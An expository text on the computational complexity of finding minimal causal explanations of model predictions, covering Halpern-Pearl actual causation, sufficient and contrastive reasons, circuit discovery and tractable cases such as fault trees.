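# Computational limits on finding minimal causal explanations of model behaviour

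## Causal models, minimal explanations and how difficulty is measured

A minimal causal explanation of a model's behaviour is a set of factors that accounts for something the model did and contains nothing superfluous. An engineer whose spam filter has sent a legitimate email to the junk folder might ask which few features of the email led to that prediction. If the filter is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons, she could also ask which few neurons produced it. If an AI agent took two hundred steps before deleting the wrong file, she might ask which few events in its log led to the deletion. Computer scientists have turned requests like these into precise computational problems. For several exact versions, they have proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm gets the right answer on every network.

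People want small explanations because they are easier to read and because they cover more cases. The whole email is always enough to explain the prediction on that email, but that explanation applies to no other email. A smaller set of features is a sufficient reason if holding them at their values fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. If the features are yes-or-no facts, each one that can be dropped from the set doubles the number of possible emails the explanation covers. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the sufficient reasons with the fewest features as the most interesting. Its example is an automated journal that rejects a paper because it is over ten pages long and uses a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. An author who knows this can tell that every other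 paper with those two features will also be rejected.

Small explanations also help with control. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons that produce a given behaviour. When a circuit has no spare neurons, removing any one neuron stops the circuit from producing the behaviour, so an engineer knows where an intervention will have an effect.

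Each of n elements is either in a candidate explanation or out of it, so there are 2^n candidates. With 30 elements there are just over a billion, which a computer can check one by one. With 300 there are about 2 × 10^90, which no computer could. But a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A list of n numbers also has 2^n subsets, yet the subset with the largest sum is easy to find because it consists of all the positive numbers. Complexity theory studies which problems have shortcuts like this.

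### Networks as causal models

Researchers use structural causal models to make "accounts for" precise. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) describes the version developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A model has exogenous variables, whose values are set outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of the other variables. A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables. If the dependencies contain no cycle, each context determines exactly one value for every endogenous variable. An intervention replaces the equation for a variable X with the constant X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged, so it can affect only X and the variables that depend on X.

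A toy spam filter shows the parts. Let x1 be 1 if the email contains a link, x2 be 1 if the sender is unknown, and x3 be 1 if the word "prize" appears; otherwise each is 0. The filter has one hidden neuron H and an output Y:

- H = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- Y = 1 (spam) if H + x3 − 1 ≥ 0, and Y = 0 otherwise

The features are exogenous, and H and Y are endogenous. H equals 1 only when the email has both a link and an unknown sender, and the filter flags an email if H is 1 or the email mentions a prize. The engineer's email has all three features, so forcing H to 0 leaves Y at 1, because "prize" alone triggers the flag. For an email with a link and an unknown sender but no "prize", the same intervention moves Y from 1 to 0. Redundancy like that in the engineer's email is one reason the Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause requires more than "had H been different, Y would have been different".

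The same translation works for any feed-forward network, in which signals travel from input to output without loops. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes such a network as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2), with the input X as the only exogenous variable and no internal randomness. Setting a neuron to zero is then an intervention, and so is patching, which replaces a neuron's activation (its value during a run) with another value, such as the one it took on a different input. In a small numerical example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), one hidden neuron has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting the neuron to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

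A causal model of a network describes the network's computation, not what the network has learned. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the computation graph of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) as a causal graph, but it explicitly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

The equations of a causal model are usually unknown in medicine or economics, but a neural network's equations are stored on disk. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and can measure and manipulate its variables with a precision that brains and economies do not allow. The hardness theorems concern this favourable case. In the problems that Adolfi and colleagues analyse, the algorithm receives the complete network, including every weight, and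 any single intervention takes about one run. Making the runs free would not help, because the obstacle is how many runs the obvious methods need. To confirm by brute force that "prize" fixes the toy filter's prediction, the engineer must try four emails, but with 300 other features she would have to try 2^300.

### Decision, counting and the complexity classes

Complexity theorists distinguish problems by the kind of answer they require. A decision problem has a yes or no answer. For example, does the flagged email have a sufficient reason with at most one feature? Yes, because "prize" is sufficient by itself. The answer to the matching search problem is the set of features itself. The answer to a counting problem is a number, such as how many of the four possible emails without "prize" the filter flags, which is one. Most theorems are about decision problems, since hardness carries over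 to search. Anyone who could quickly find a smallest explanation could count its elements and so tell whether one of size at most k exists, for any k.

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Determining whether a network flags a particular email is in P, since it takes one run of the network.

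NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The problem "Can altering at most k features change the prediction?" is in NP, with the altered email as the certificate. For the engineer's email, the answer is no at k = 1 and yes at k = 2, because removing both "prize" and the link changes the prediction. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be altered to change the prediction.

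Problems in coNP have short certificates for no-answers. One example is deciding whether a given set of features fixes the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If the proposed set contains only the link, an email with a link, a known sender and no "prize" is enough to refute it, because the model's prediction for that email is different. In general, there is no comparably short certificate that a proposed set is correct.

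Asking for a small sufficient reason combines the two. Is there a set of at most k features such that, for every way of filling in the rest, the prediction stays the same? Problems of this exists-forall form make up Σ2P. They are the problems that would be in NP if an oracle could answer any NP question in a single step. Π2P reverses the order to forall-exists: for every set of at most k features, is there some way of filling in the rest that changes the prediction? For the engineer's email with k = 1, the answer to the Σ2P question is yes and the answer to the Π2P question is no, because keeping "prize" fixed is enough to guarantee the prediction.

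#P, finally, is the class of counting problems that ask how many certificates pass a quick check, such as how many emails with a given sender status the filter flags. Barceló and colleagues read the count as a probability: if the unspecified features were independent coin tosses, an email without "prize" would have a one in four chance of landing in the junk folder.

Most researchers believe that P is strictly smaller than NP and NP strictly smaller than Σ2P. Nobody has proved either.

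### Reductions and completeness

Hardness proofs use reductions. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then give a fast one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. For example, "(x or y) and not x" is satisfiable because it is true when x is false and y is true.

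The same hardness applies to networks because their neurons can act as logic gates. Barceló and colleagues build NOT as max(0, 1 − x) and the AND of m inputs as max(0, x1 + … + xm − (m − 1)), and combine them to get OR. Any logical formula can therefore be written as a network of comparable size. The toy filter's hidden neuron is an AND gate of this kind with m = 2.

Their proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether k changes to an input can alter a prediction starts from Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether some k vertices in a graph touch every edge. They give each vertex a variable, write "u or v" for every edge between u and v, and join these clauses with "and". They then build a network that computes this formula. When all inputs are 0, the output is 0, and switching some inputs to 1 flips the output exactly when the corresponding vertices touch every edge. In a triangle,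 any two vertices touch every edge but a single vertex does not, so the smallest change to the input has size two. A fast algorithm for finding smallest changes would therefore give fast algorithms for Vertex Cover and every other problem in NP.

The network in this argument is built from a graph rather than trained. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some networks, but this does not determine how often such an algorithm fails on trained networks.

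Knowing a problem's exact complexity class also helps engineers tell whether they can efficiently translate it into SAT and use existing solvers, which work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a circuit of bounded size reproduces a network's output on one input is NP-complete, so this problem can be translated. Requiring agreement on all inputs makes the problem Σ2P-complete, and an efficient translation into SAT would then imply that NP and Σ2P are equal, which researchers believe is false.

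### Small parameters and approximate answers

People want small explanations, so it matters whether the search is fast when the answer is small. Parameterized complexity addresses this question by separating a parameter k, such as the size of the explanation, from the input size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where the exponent c does not depend on k. Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable when k is the size of the cover. Every edge needs at least one endpoint in the cover, so an algorithm can repeatedly pick an uncovered edge and try adding each of its two endpoints. After k picks there are at most 2^k branches.

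Clique, which asks for k vertices all joined to one another, seems to allow no such algorithm. The direct method tries every set of k vertices, which for k = 10 in a graph of 1,000 vertices means about 2.6 × 10^23 sets, compared with about a thousand branches for Vertex Cover. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as Clique under reductions that keep the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, states the usual assumption that no algorithm solves Clique in time f(k) · n^c for any computable f and constant c. This assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, and has not itself been refuted.

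If finding an explanation of size k is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter, a small k does not by itself make the search tractable. The choice of parameter needs care, as Adolfi and colleagues note. Bounding both the depth and width of a network bounds the size of the whole network, which makes every question about it trivially tractable.

Another option is to accept an explanation somewhat larger than the smallest. An additive approximation exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed number d of elements, and a multiplicative one by at most a fixed fraction ε of the minimum. If the smallest circuit has 40 neurons, d = 5 allows 45 and ε = 1/2 allows 60. Vertex Cover has a simple algorithm with ε = 1, which repeatedly picks an uncovered edge and adds both its endpoints to the cover until every edge is covered. The picked edges share no vertices, and any cover needs at least one endpoint of each,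 so the result is at most twice the minimum. Some problems have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a family of algorithms that can get arbitrarily close to the minimum but take longer as the allowed error shrinks. All these approximations allow a larger answer, but it must still be a valid explanation. Probabilistic notions instead allow the algorithm to be occasionally wrong or occasionally slow.

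### Checking, pruning and minimising

A request for a minimal explanation can mean three tasks that differ in difficulty. The engineer may want to check a candidate she already has, find a subset-minimal explanation (one with no proper subset that is also an explanation), or find a minimum explanation (one with the fewest elements possible). In the toy filter, the link and the unknown sender together fix the prediction and neither does so alone, so the pair is subset-minimal. It is not minimum, because "prize" fixes the prediction by itself.

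If she can check candidates, she can prune. She starts with all three features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping a feature only when the rest would no longer fix the prediction. If she drops "prize" first, she ends with the pair, but if she drops the link first, she ends with "prize" alone. Nothing indicates in advance which order will lead to the minimum. Any order needs only n checks, because the test is monotone, meaning that once a set of features fixes the prediction, every larger set containing it does too. This isn't true of circuits, where an added neuron with a negative weight can undo what a smaller circuit achieved.

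The tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for decision trees, which reach a prediction by testing one feature after another. Barceló and colleagues report that checking a sufficient reason for a tree takes polynomial time, so pruning one does too, but deciding whether one of size k exists is NP-complete. For a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, even a minimum sufficient reason is easy to find by ranking the features by how strongly each supports the prediction and keeping just enough from the top. Both checking and minimizing are harder for multilayer networks, where checking is coNP-complete and deciding whether a sufficient reason of size k exists is Σ2P-complete.

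## Actual causes and the cost of deciding them

An actual cause is a fact that brought about a particular outcome in a particular situation. It can be an input, the activation of a hidden neuron, or a single event in an agent's log. Under the but-for test, which lawyers use, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example to show where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw broke the bottle, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if she had not thrown. The engineer's spam email has the same kind of redundancy.

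A model with variables only for the two throws (ST and BT) and the shattering (BS) cannot tell the children apart, because the equation "BS = ST or BT" treats them alike. Halpern and Pearl therefore add SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and BH = 0 otherwise
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and BS = 0 otherwise

When both children throw, every variable is 1 except BH, which is 0.

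### Three versions of the definition

A candidate cause X = x consists of one or more endogenous variables with their values. It is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both occur.
- AC2: the outcome depends on X, in a sense that differs between the versions.
- AC3: no proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes padding. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

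Every version of AC2 repeats the but-for test while holding some other variables fixed. W denotes the fixed variables, and Z denotes all the remaining endogenous variables, including X.

- Original (2001): there are values w for W and x′ for X such that (a) forcing X = x′ and W = w prevents the outcome, and (b) forcing X = x and W = w preserves the outcome, even after resetting any subset of Z to its actual values.
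- Updated (2005): the same, except that (b) must also hold when one forces only some of the variables in W, whichever they are, to their values in w.
- Modified (2015): W may take only its actual values, and (a) is the whole condition.

The modified version does not need (b), because setting variables to values they already have changes nothing. In all three versions, the witness consists of W, its values and x′.

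Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause, with BH = 0 as the witness. Setting ST to 0 makes SH = 0. Billy's rock would then hit, but we hold BH at its actual value of 0, so BS = 0 and the bottle survives. Billy's throw is not a cause because it has no witness. Setting BT to 0 leaves ST and SH at 1, so the bottle shatters whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

The original and updated definitions give the same verdicts for different reasons. For Suzy, they allow W = {BT} with BT set to 0, and the bottle then shatters exactly when she throws. The corresponding choice for Billy, W = {ST} with ST set to 0, satisfies (a) but not (b), because resetting BH to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle intact even though Billy throws.

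Counterexamples prompted both revisions. In one by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, there are two ways for a prisoner to die: B can fire a gun that A has loaded for him, or C can act alone with a second gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it lets us suppose that B shot and C did not. The updated definition does not, because if C is stopped and B still does not shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun.

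Another case counts against the updated definition too. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Under the original and updated definitions, the antidote is a cause of survival because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. The modified definition does not allow the test of the antidote to assume poison that was never there, so the antidote alone is not a cause. The antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause, which Halpern finds not so unreasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ.

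The modified definition also treats redundant causes differently. Suppose lightning and a dropped match each suffice to burn down a forest, and both occur. Each is a cause under the original and updated definitions. Under the modified definition, only the pair is a cause, because preventing the fire requires changing both, and each event is only part of that cause. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under the other two.

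### Where the complexity comes from

Given a candidate, a witness and a set of variables to reset, checking (a) and (b) takes two runs of the model. The problem is hard because there are so many possible choices. Each "there is" or "for every" in the definition can add a layer to the search.

The original AC2 has the form "there is a witness such that, for every subset of Z, the outcome persists", which is the exists-forall form of Σ2P. Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved in *Complexity Results for Structure-Based Causality* that deciding actual causation under this definition is Σ2P-complete. A cause under this definition is always a single variable, so AC3 holds automatically and adds no complexity.

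If every variable has only two values, the original problem is only NP-complete. In such a binary model, one can always choose the witness so that every variable in Z has its actual value when X = x and W = w. Resetting some of them to their actual values then changes nothing, so one run replaces the check over all subsets. Suzy's witness BT = 0 works like this, because when she throws and Billy does not, SH, BH and BS have the values they had in reality. With three or more values the shortcut can fail, because a variable in Z may take one value when X = x, another when X = x′, and a third in reality.

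The updated definition adds the quantifier "for every subset of W", which remains in binary models. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues therefore found that deciding single-variable causes is Σ2P-complete in both binary and general models. Causes under this definition can also contain several variables, so AC3 is no longer trivial. It requires that, for every proper subset of X and every possible witness, the witness fails in some way. This is a forall-exists condition, so checking it is Π2P-complete. Because a candidate must satisfy both a Σ2P condition and a Π2P condition, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues introduced the class D2P for such combinations and classified the full problem as D2P-complete.

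The modified definition fixes the values of W and drops (b). AC2 becomes a plain "there is" condition, which puts it in NP, and AC3 becomes a plain "for every" condition, which puts it in coNP. Problems that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition form the class DP. A standard example is deciding whether the largest clique in a graph has exactly k vertices, which requires that some k vertices are all joined to one another and that no k + 1 are. Halpern showed that the modified problem is DP-complete, and NP-complete for single-variable candidates. His reductions use only two-valued variables, so both results hold even for binary models.

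| Definition | Candidates of any size | Single variables | Single variables, binary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ2P-complete | Σ2P-complete | NP-complete |
| Updated | D2P-complete | Σ2P-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Modified | DP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Papers often summarise this table as "deciding actual causes is NP-complete". *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) says this of the Halpern-Pearl definition in general, and attributes the complexity partly to the need to enforce minimality. The statement is correct for single variables under the modified definition and for binary models under the original one. For candidates with more than one variable under the modified definition, the minimality requirement takes the problem out of NP, unless NP = coNP.

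An NP question takes one call to a SAT solver, and a DP question takes two, one that must find a solution and one that must show that none exists. Researchers expect that no polynomial number of calls is enough for Σ2P-complete questions.

### Halpern's reduction from satisfiability

To prove NP-hardness, Halpern translates a logical formula φ with variables X1, …, Xn into a causal model. The model has one exogenous variable U and these equations:

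- X0 = U
- Xi = X0 for each i from 1 to n
- Y = X0 and φ

In the context U = 0, every variable is 0. The question is whether X0 = 0 is an actual cause of Y = 0.

Take φ to be "(X1 or X2) and not X1", which has the same form as the satisfiable formula in the previous section. The test sets X0 to 1. X1 and X2 then follow it to 1, except where the witness holds them at their actual value of 0. There are four choices:

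| Held at 0 | X1 | X2 | φ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | false | 0 |
| X1 | 0 | 1 | true | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 0 | false | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | false | 0 |

Holding only X1 turns Y to 1, so X0 = 0 is a cause. This row matches the assignment that satisfies the formula, with X1 false and X2 true. Holding a variable corresponds to making it false, and releasing it to making it true. Adding "and not X2" makes the formula unsatisfiable, so Y stays 0 in all four rows and X0 = 0 is not a cause. The equation for Y includes X0 so that Y = 0 in the actual context, even for a formula such as "not X1" that is true when every variable is false.

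A formula with n variables gives a model with only n + 2 endogenous variables but a table with 2^n rows. The candidate cause is a single variable, so the only difficulty is choosing which variables to hold fixed.

### What minimality adds

Proving that a candidate is minimal requires ruling out every witness for every smaller set, while a single smaller set and its witness are enough to disprove it. Halpern connects minimality to unsatisfiability by adding a spare variable to the model and taking all the variables that feed into Y as the candidate. If φ is satisfiable, the candidate passes AC2 without the spare variable, so AC3 holds only if φ is unsatisfiable.

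Showing that AC2 is NP-hard and AC3 is coNP-hard does not by itself make the combination DP-hard. Recognising satisfiable formulas is NP-complete and recognising unsatisfiable ones is coNP-complete, yet no formula is both, so the combined question is trivial. Halpern's proof skips this step, as does a general lemma in the 2014 paper by Aleksandrowicz and colleagues. For the modified definition, a slightly larger model fills the gap. Take two formulas, φ and ψ, with no variables in common:

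- A = U and B = U
- every variable of φ and of ψ copies A
- Y = A and ((B and φ) or ψ)

In the context U = 0, every variable is 0, and the candidate cause of Y = 0 is the pair A = 0, B = 0. Setting both A and B to 1 can change Y to 1 if φ or ψ is satisfiable. Setting only A to 1 can do so only if ψ is satisfiable, and setting only B to 1 never can. The pair is therefore an actual cause exactly when φ is satisfiable and ψ is not. Deciding whether this holds for an arbitrary pair of formulas is a standard DP-complete problem.

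For the updated definition, the two reductions by Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that the causality problem itself is both Σ2P-hard and Π2P-hard, so it is in neither class unless the two are equal.

### Responsibility and blame

Causation is all or nothing, which can hide large differences in how much each cause matters. If Mr. G beats Mr. B by 11 votes to 0, each of his voters is a cause of his victory under the original and updated definitions, just as in a 6–5 win. Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced the degree of responsibility to distinguish these cases. A variable's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on it. In the 6–5 vote k = 0, so each of Mr. G's voters has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 vote five others must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. Under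 the modified definition, the same redundancy makes the cause larger, since any six of the eleven voters together form one cause.

Computing the degree takes little more than deciding causation repeatedly. An algorithm can query an oracle on whether k is at most some number and halve the remaining range each time, so a model with a thousand variables takes about ten queries. Under the original definition, the oracle must decide NP problems for binary models and Σ2P problems for general ones, and computing the degree is complete for the corresponding class of functions. Under the updated definition, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that single-variable causes require a Σ2P oracle even in binary models. For causes of any size, the oracle must decide D2P problems.

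An agent who does not know the true situation can be assigned a degree of blame, which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility over the situations they consider possible. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. Computing blame requires the same kinds of oracle as computing responsibility, although the algorithm may have to make many queries in parallel.

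### Models in which causes are easy to find

The hardness results allow arbitrary causal graphs, and deciding causes is much easier on some restricted graphs. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, gave what they believed were the first explicit tractability results for the original definition. They first delete the variables that can't matter, which are all those except the ones on a path from the candidate to the outcome and the ones that feed directly into such a path. If the remaining graph is a tree that leads to the outcome, and the number of values and parents per variable is bounded, deciding whether a single variable is a cause takes polynomial time.

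Their algorithm works backwards from the outcome. At each variable on the path from the candidate, it uses only the sets from the previous step to compute which sets of values could change the outcome under some setting of the side branches. This works because the side branches of a tree share no variables, so a choice at one step doesn't restrict the choices at another. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) applies a related notion, functional causality, to the answers of database queries. Deciding functional causality is NP-hard in general, but on trees with a bounded number of parents per variable, deciding it and computing responsibility both take polynomial time.

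Eiter and Lukasiewicz extend the method to layered graphs, in which every arrow runs from one layer to the next and no layer has more than some constant number of variables. Feed-forward networks have this shape, and the number of layers can grow freely. Width is the obstacle, because the algorithm keeps track of sets of joint values for a layer. A layer of l two-valued variables has 2^l joint values and 2^(2^l) sets of them, which is 256 sets for three variables and over four billion for five. The algorithm is therefore impractical for real networks, whose layers contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, most with far more than two possible values.

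A faster option is to settle for a set that certainly contains all the causes. In *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, Cheney (2010) considers provenance graphs, which record the data and processing steps behind a result. Simple rules are enough to trace every link back from a result in polynomial time. Deciding actual causes is NP-hard even with two-valued variables, so such rules cannot identify the causes exactly in general unless P = NP. They return every cause, but possibly with many irrelevant items. In the rock-throwing model, they would return Billy's throw along with Suzy's.

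Fault trees show how much the choice of definition can matter within a restricted class. Engineers use them to describe how component failures combine, through AND and OR gates, to make a whole system fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses the example of the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, which members of the public ring when an underwater camera shows fish waiting at a lock. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to act. The logic is the same as in the toy spam filter, with the power cut in place of "prize" and the two human failures in place of the link and the unknown sender.

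For fault trees, Caltais and colleagues prove that checking a cause takes polynomial time under the modified definition and is NP-complete under the other two. Fault trees have no NOT gates, so repairing one component never makes another fail. To test a candidate cause under the modified definition, one repairs its components and checks whether the system recovers. Holding other variables at their actual values can never help it recover, so there is no need to search for a witness, the set of variables to hold fixed.

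Minimality is also easy to check. Because the test is monotone, we only need to try leaving out one component of the candidate at a time. Suppose the electricity, the public and the operator all fail. Fixing both the electricity failure and the public's failure opens the lock, but fixing either alone does not, so the pair is a cause. The whole check takes quadratic time.

Under the original definition, an event causes the system failure if a path of failed events leads from it to the top and no AND gate on the path shares an input with an OR gate on the path. The updated definition adds another condition on the path. Under both definitions, causes are single events. Checking one path is quick, but there can be exponentially many paths when events feed several gates. Caltais and colleagues encode satisfiability in the choice among these paths.

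The obstacle appears to be uncommon in practice. Of 54 real-world fault trees in a benchmark, only 10 have any path on which an AND gate and an OR gate share an input. For the original definition, Caltais and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the number of these conflicting pairs, which makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable. The algorithm takes polynomial time on the other 44 trees. Under the modified definition, checking each cause is fast, but a tree can have exponentially many causes, so listing them all can take exponential time.

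This argument doesn't apply to neural networks in general, because negative weights can act like NOT gates. The rock-throwing model also includes a negation, since stopping Suzy's rock lets Billy's hit, which is why the witness has to hold BH fixed.

### Whether the cheaper definition is better

Halpern counts lower complexity among the advantages of the modified definition, alongside its simplicity and its verdicts on problem cases. The lower complexity is a by-product of a change he made for other reasons. People who argue that Suzy broke the bottle point to what happened: her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Restricting witnesses to actual values captures this reliance on what happened and also removes a quantifier. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to prove any definition right, and that the best one can hope for is to show that a definition is useful.

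Several cases support the restriction. In one, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Nobody would call B's voters causes of A's victory, and under all three definitions they are not. But if a third candidate, C, is on the ballot but gets no votes, B's voters become causes under the original and updated definitions. This is because those definitions let us suppose that eight of A's voters switch to C. A would then lead C by one vote, and a B voter who also switched to C would create a tie. Under the modified definition, B's voters are still not causes.

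Other cases count against the modified definition. Halpern discusses a group of five with three voting rules. If the first two members agree, their choice wins. If the last four all vote against the first, the first member's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go on a round-up and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes. Under the modified definition, only the first member's vote is a cause, because if the second member had switched, the last four would have agreed against the first and the group would still have gone. Halpern's intuition is that both votes are causes, and he gets that result by adding variables that record which rule was in force.

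In another case, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Only A is a cause under the modified definition, although the law would typically treat B as a contributor. Halpern suggests handling this with degrees of blame. In some cases, all three definitions give the wrong answer. If the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, all three count the antidote as a cause of survival, even though it only counteracts a poison that would not have been there without it. To exclude it, Halpern adds a ranking of how normal different situations are.

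The choice of variables can matter as much as the choice of definition. Caltais and colleagues compare two models of the doorbell that always give the same result, one with a variable for "the alert fails" and one without. Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not. Under the original definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock's failure only in the model without that variable. By the same reasoning, two networks that compute the same function can have different actual causes for the same output if their intermediate neurons differ.

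The modified definition also reduces the computation less when the question is whether one factor is part of a cause. Under this definition, the link in the engineer's email is not a cause of the flag by itself, but the link and "prize" together are. To find out whether the link belongs to some cause, she would have to find a set that contains it, along with a witness, and then confirm that no smaller set passes. That question again has the exists-forall form of Σ2P.

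## Smallest sets of input features that explain a prediction

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (x1) and either collateral (x2) or a guarantor (x3). Each feature is 1 or 0, and the model computes f = x1 and (x2 or x3). An applicant with all three features, the input (1,1,1), gets the loan. She might ask why the model approved her, or what would have made it reject her.

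The first question is answered by a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever the other features are. The set {1,2} is sufficient because income and collateral secure the loan with or without a guarantor. {1,3} and {1,2,3} are also sufficient, but only {1,2} and {1,3} are subset-minimal. The second question is answered by a contrastive reason, a set of features that can change the prediction while the other features stay as they are. The set {1} is contrastive because losing the income is enough for a rejection. {2,3} is contrastive because losing both the collateral and the guarantor is enough, though losing only one of them is not. These are the only two subset-minimal contrastive reasons.

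Researchers who work with logic call a subset-minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a prime implicant. Some papers use "sufficient reason" only for subset-minimal sets.

Changing the features in a contrastive reason does not always change the prediction. If income were a number, it could be contrastive because one very low value leads to a rejection, even if most other values don't. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a stronger explanation that states both what to change and what to keep. For example, a second applicant has an income but no collateral or guarantor, so the model rejects him. He would get the loan if he added collateral and kept his income, with or without a guarantor. The part to keep comes from a sufficient reason for approving the changed application. Here that reason consists of income and collateral,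 and he keeps the income because he already had it.

### Each kind of reason determines the other

A set S is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason. If S contains no feature from some contrastive reason, we can change the prediction by changing only features outside S, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with the applicant's on S but gets a different prediction. The features on which the two inputs differ form a contrastive reason, and S contains none of them.

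A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one element of every set in the family. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive reasons. By a similar argument, the subset-minimal contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal sufficient reasons. In the loan example, a set that hits both contrastive reasons, {1} and {2,3}, must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, which gives the sufficient reasons {1,2} and {1,3}. A set that hits both of these must contain either 1 or both 2 and 3, which gives {1} and {2,3} again.

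Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this duality in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. The duality implies that a feature belongs to some subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some subset-minimal contrastive one, a result included in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). It also implies that a feature that is contrastive by itself, like the income, belongs to every sufficient reason.

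Such features can expose a model's shortcuts. Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For some images, changing a single pixel at the edge changed the prediction. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the model had learned to rely on them.

The duality also gives an algorithm for finding a minimum sufficient reason. The algorithm keeps a list of the contrastive reasons it has found, computes a smallest set that hits all of them, and checks whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample gives a new contrastive reason to add to the list. For the loan, the list starts empty, so the first candidate is the empty set. It isn't sufficient, and the algorithm adds {1} to the list. The next candidate, {1}, fails on the input (1,0,0), which adds {2,3}. The next, {1,2}, is sufficient.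 It is also minimum, because any sufficient reason has to hit every set on the list and no smaller set does.

Finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation solvers can solve this problem in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching for a minimum explanation directly. However, the number of contrastive reasons can grow exponentially.

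Ignatiev and colleagues trained ensembles of shallow trees on six datasets and listed every subset-minimal sufficient and contrastive reason for each prediction. The lists stayed short for these small models. On a German credit dataset, applicants had an average of 59 sufficient reasons and 67 contrastive ones, and finding them all took about 17 seconds. On a dataset of online loans, the average was about two of each, found in about a tenth of a second. The contrastive reasons were usually smaller than the sufficient ones, and many had only one feature.

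### Contrastive reasons as actual causes

A subset-minimal contrastive reason is an actual cause in a simple causal model where the context sets each feature separately and only the output depends on the features. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, changing a candidate cause must be able to change the outcome while some other variables are held at their actual values. In this model the other features keep their actual values anyway, because no feature depends on another. The condition is therefore that changing the candidate's features can change the prediction, which is the definition of a contrastive reason. The Halpern-Pearl definition also requires that no proper subset of the candidate meets this condition, which makes the reason subset-minimal. Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove this equivalence in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*.

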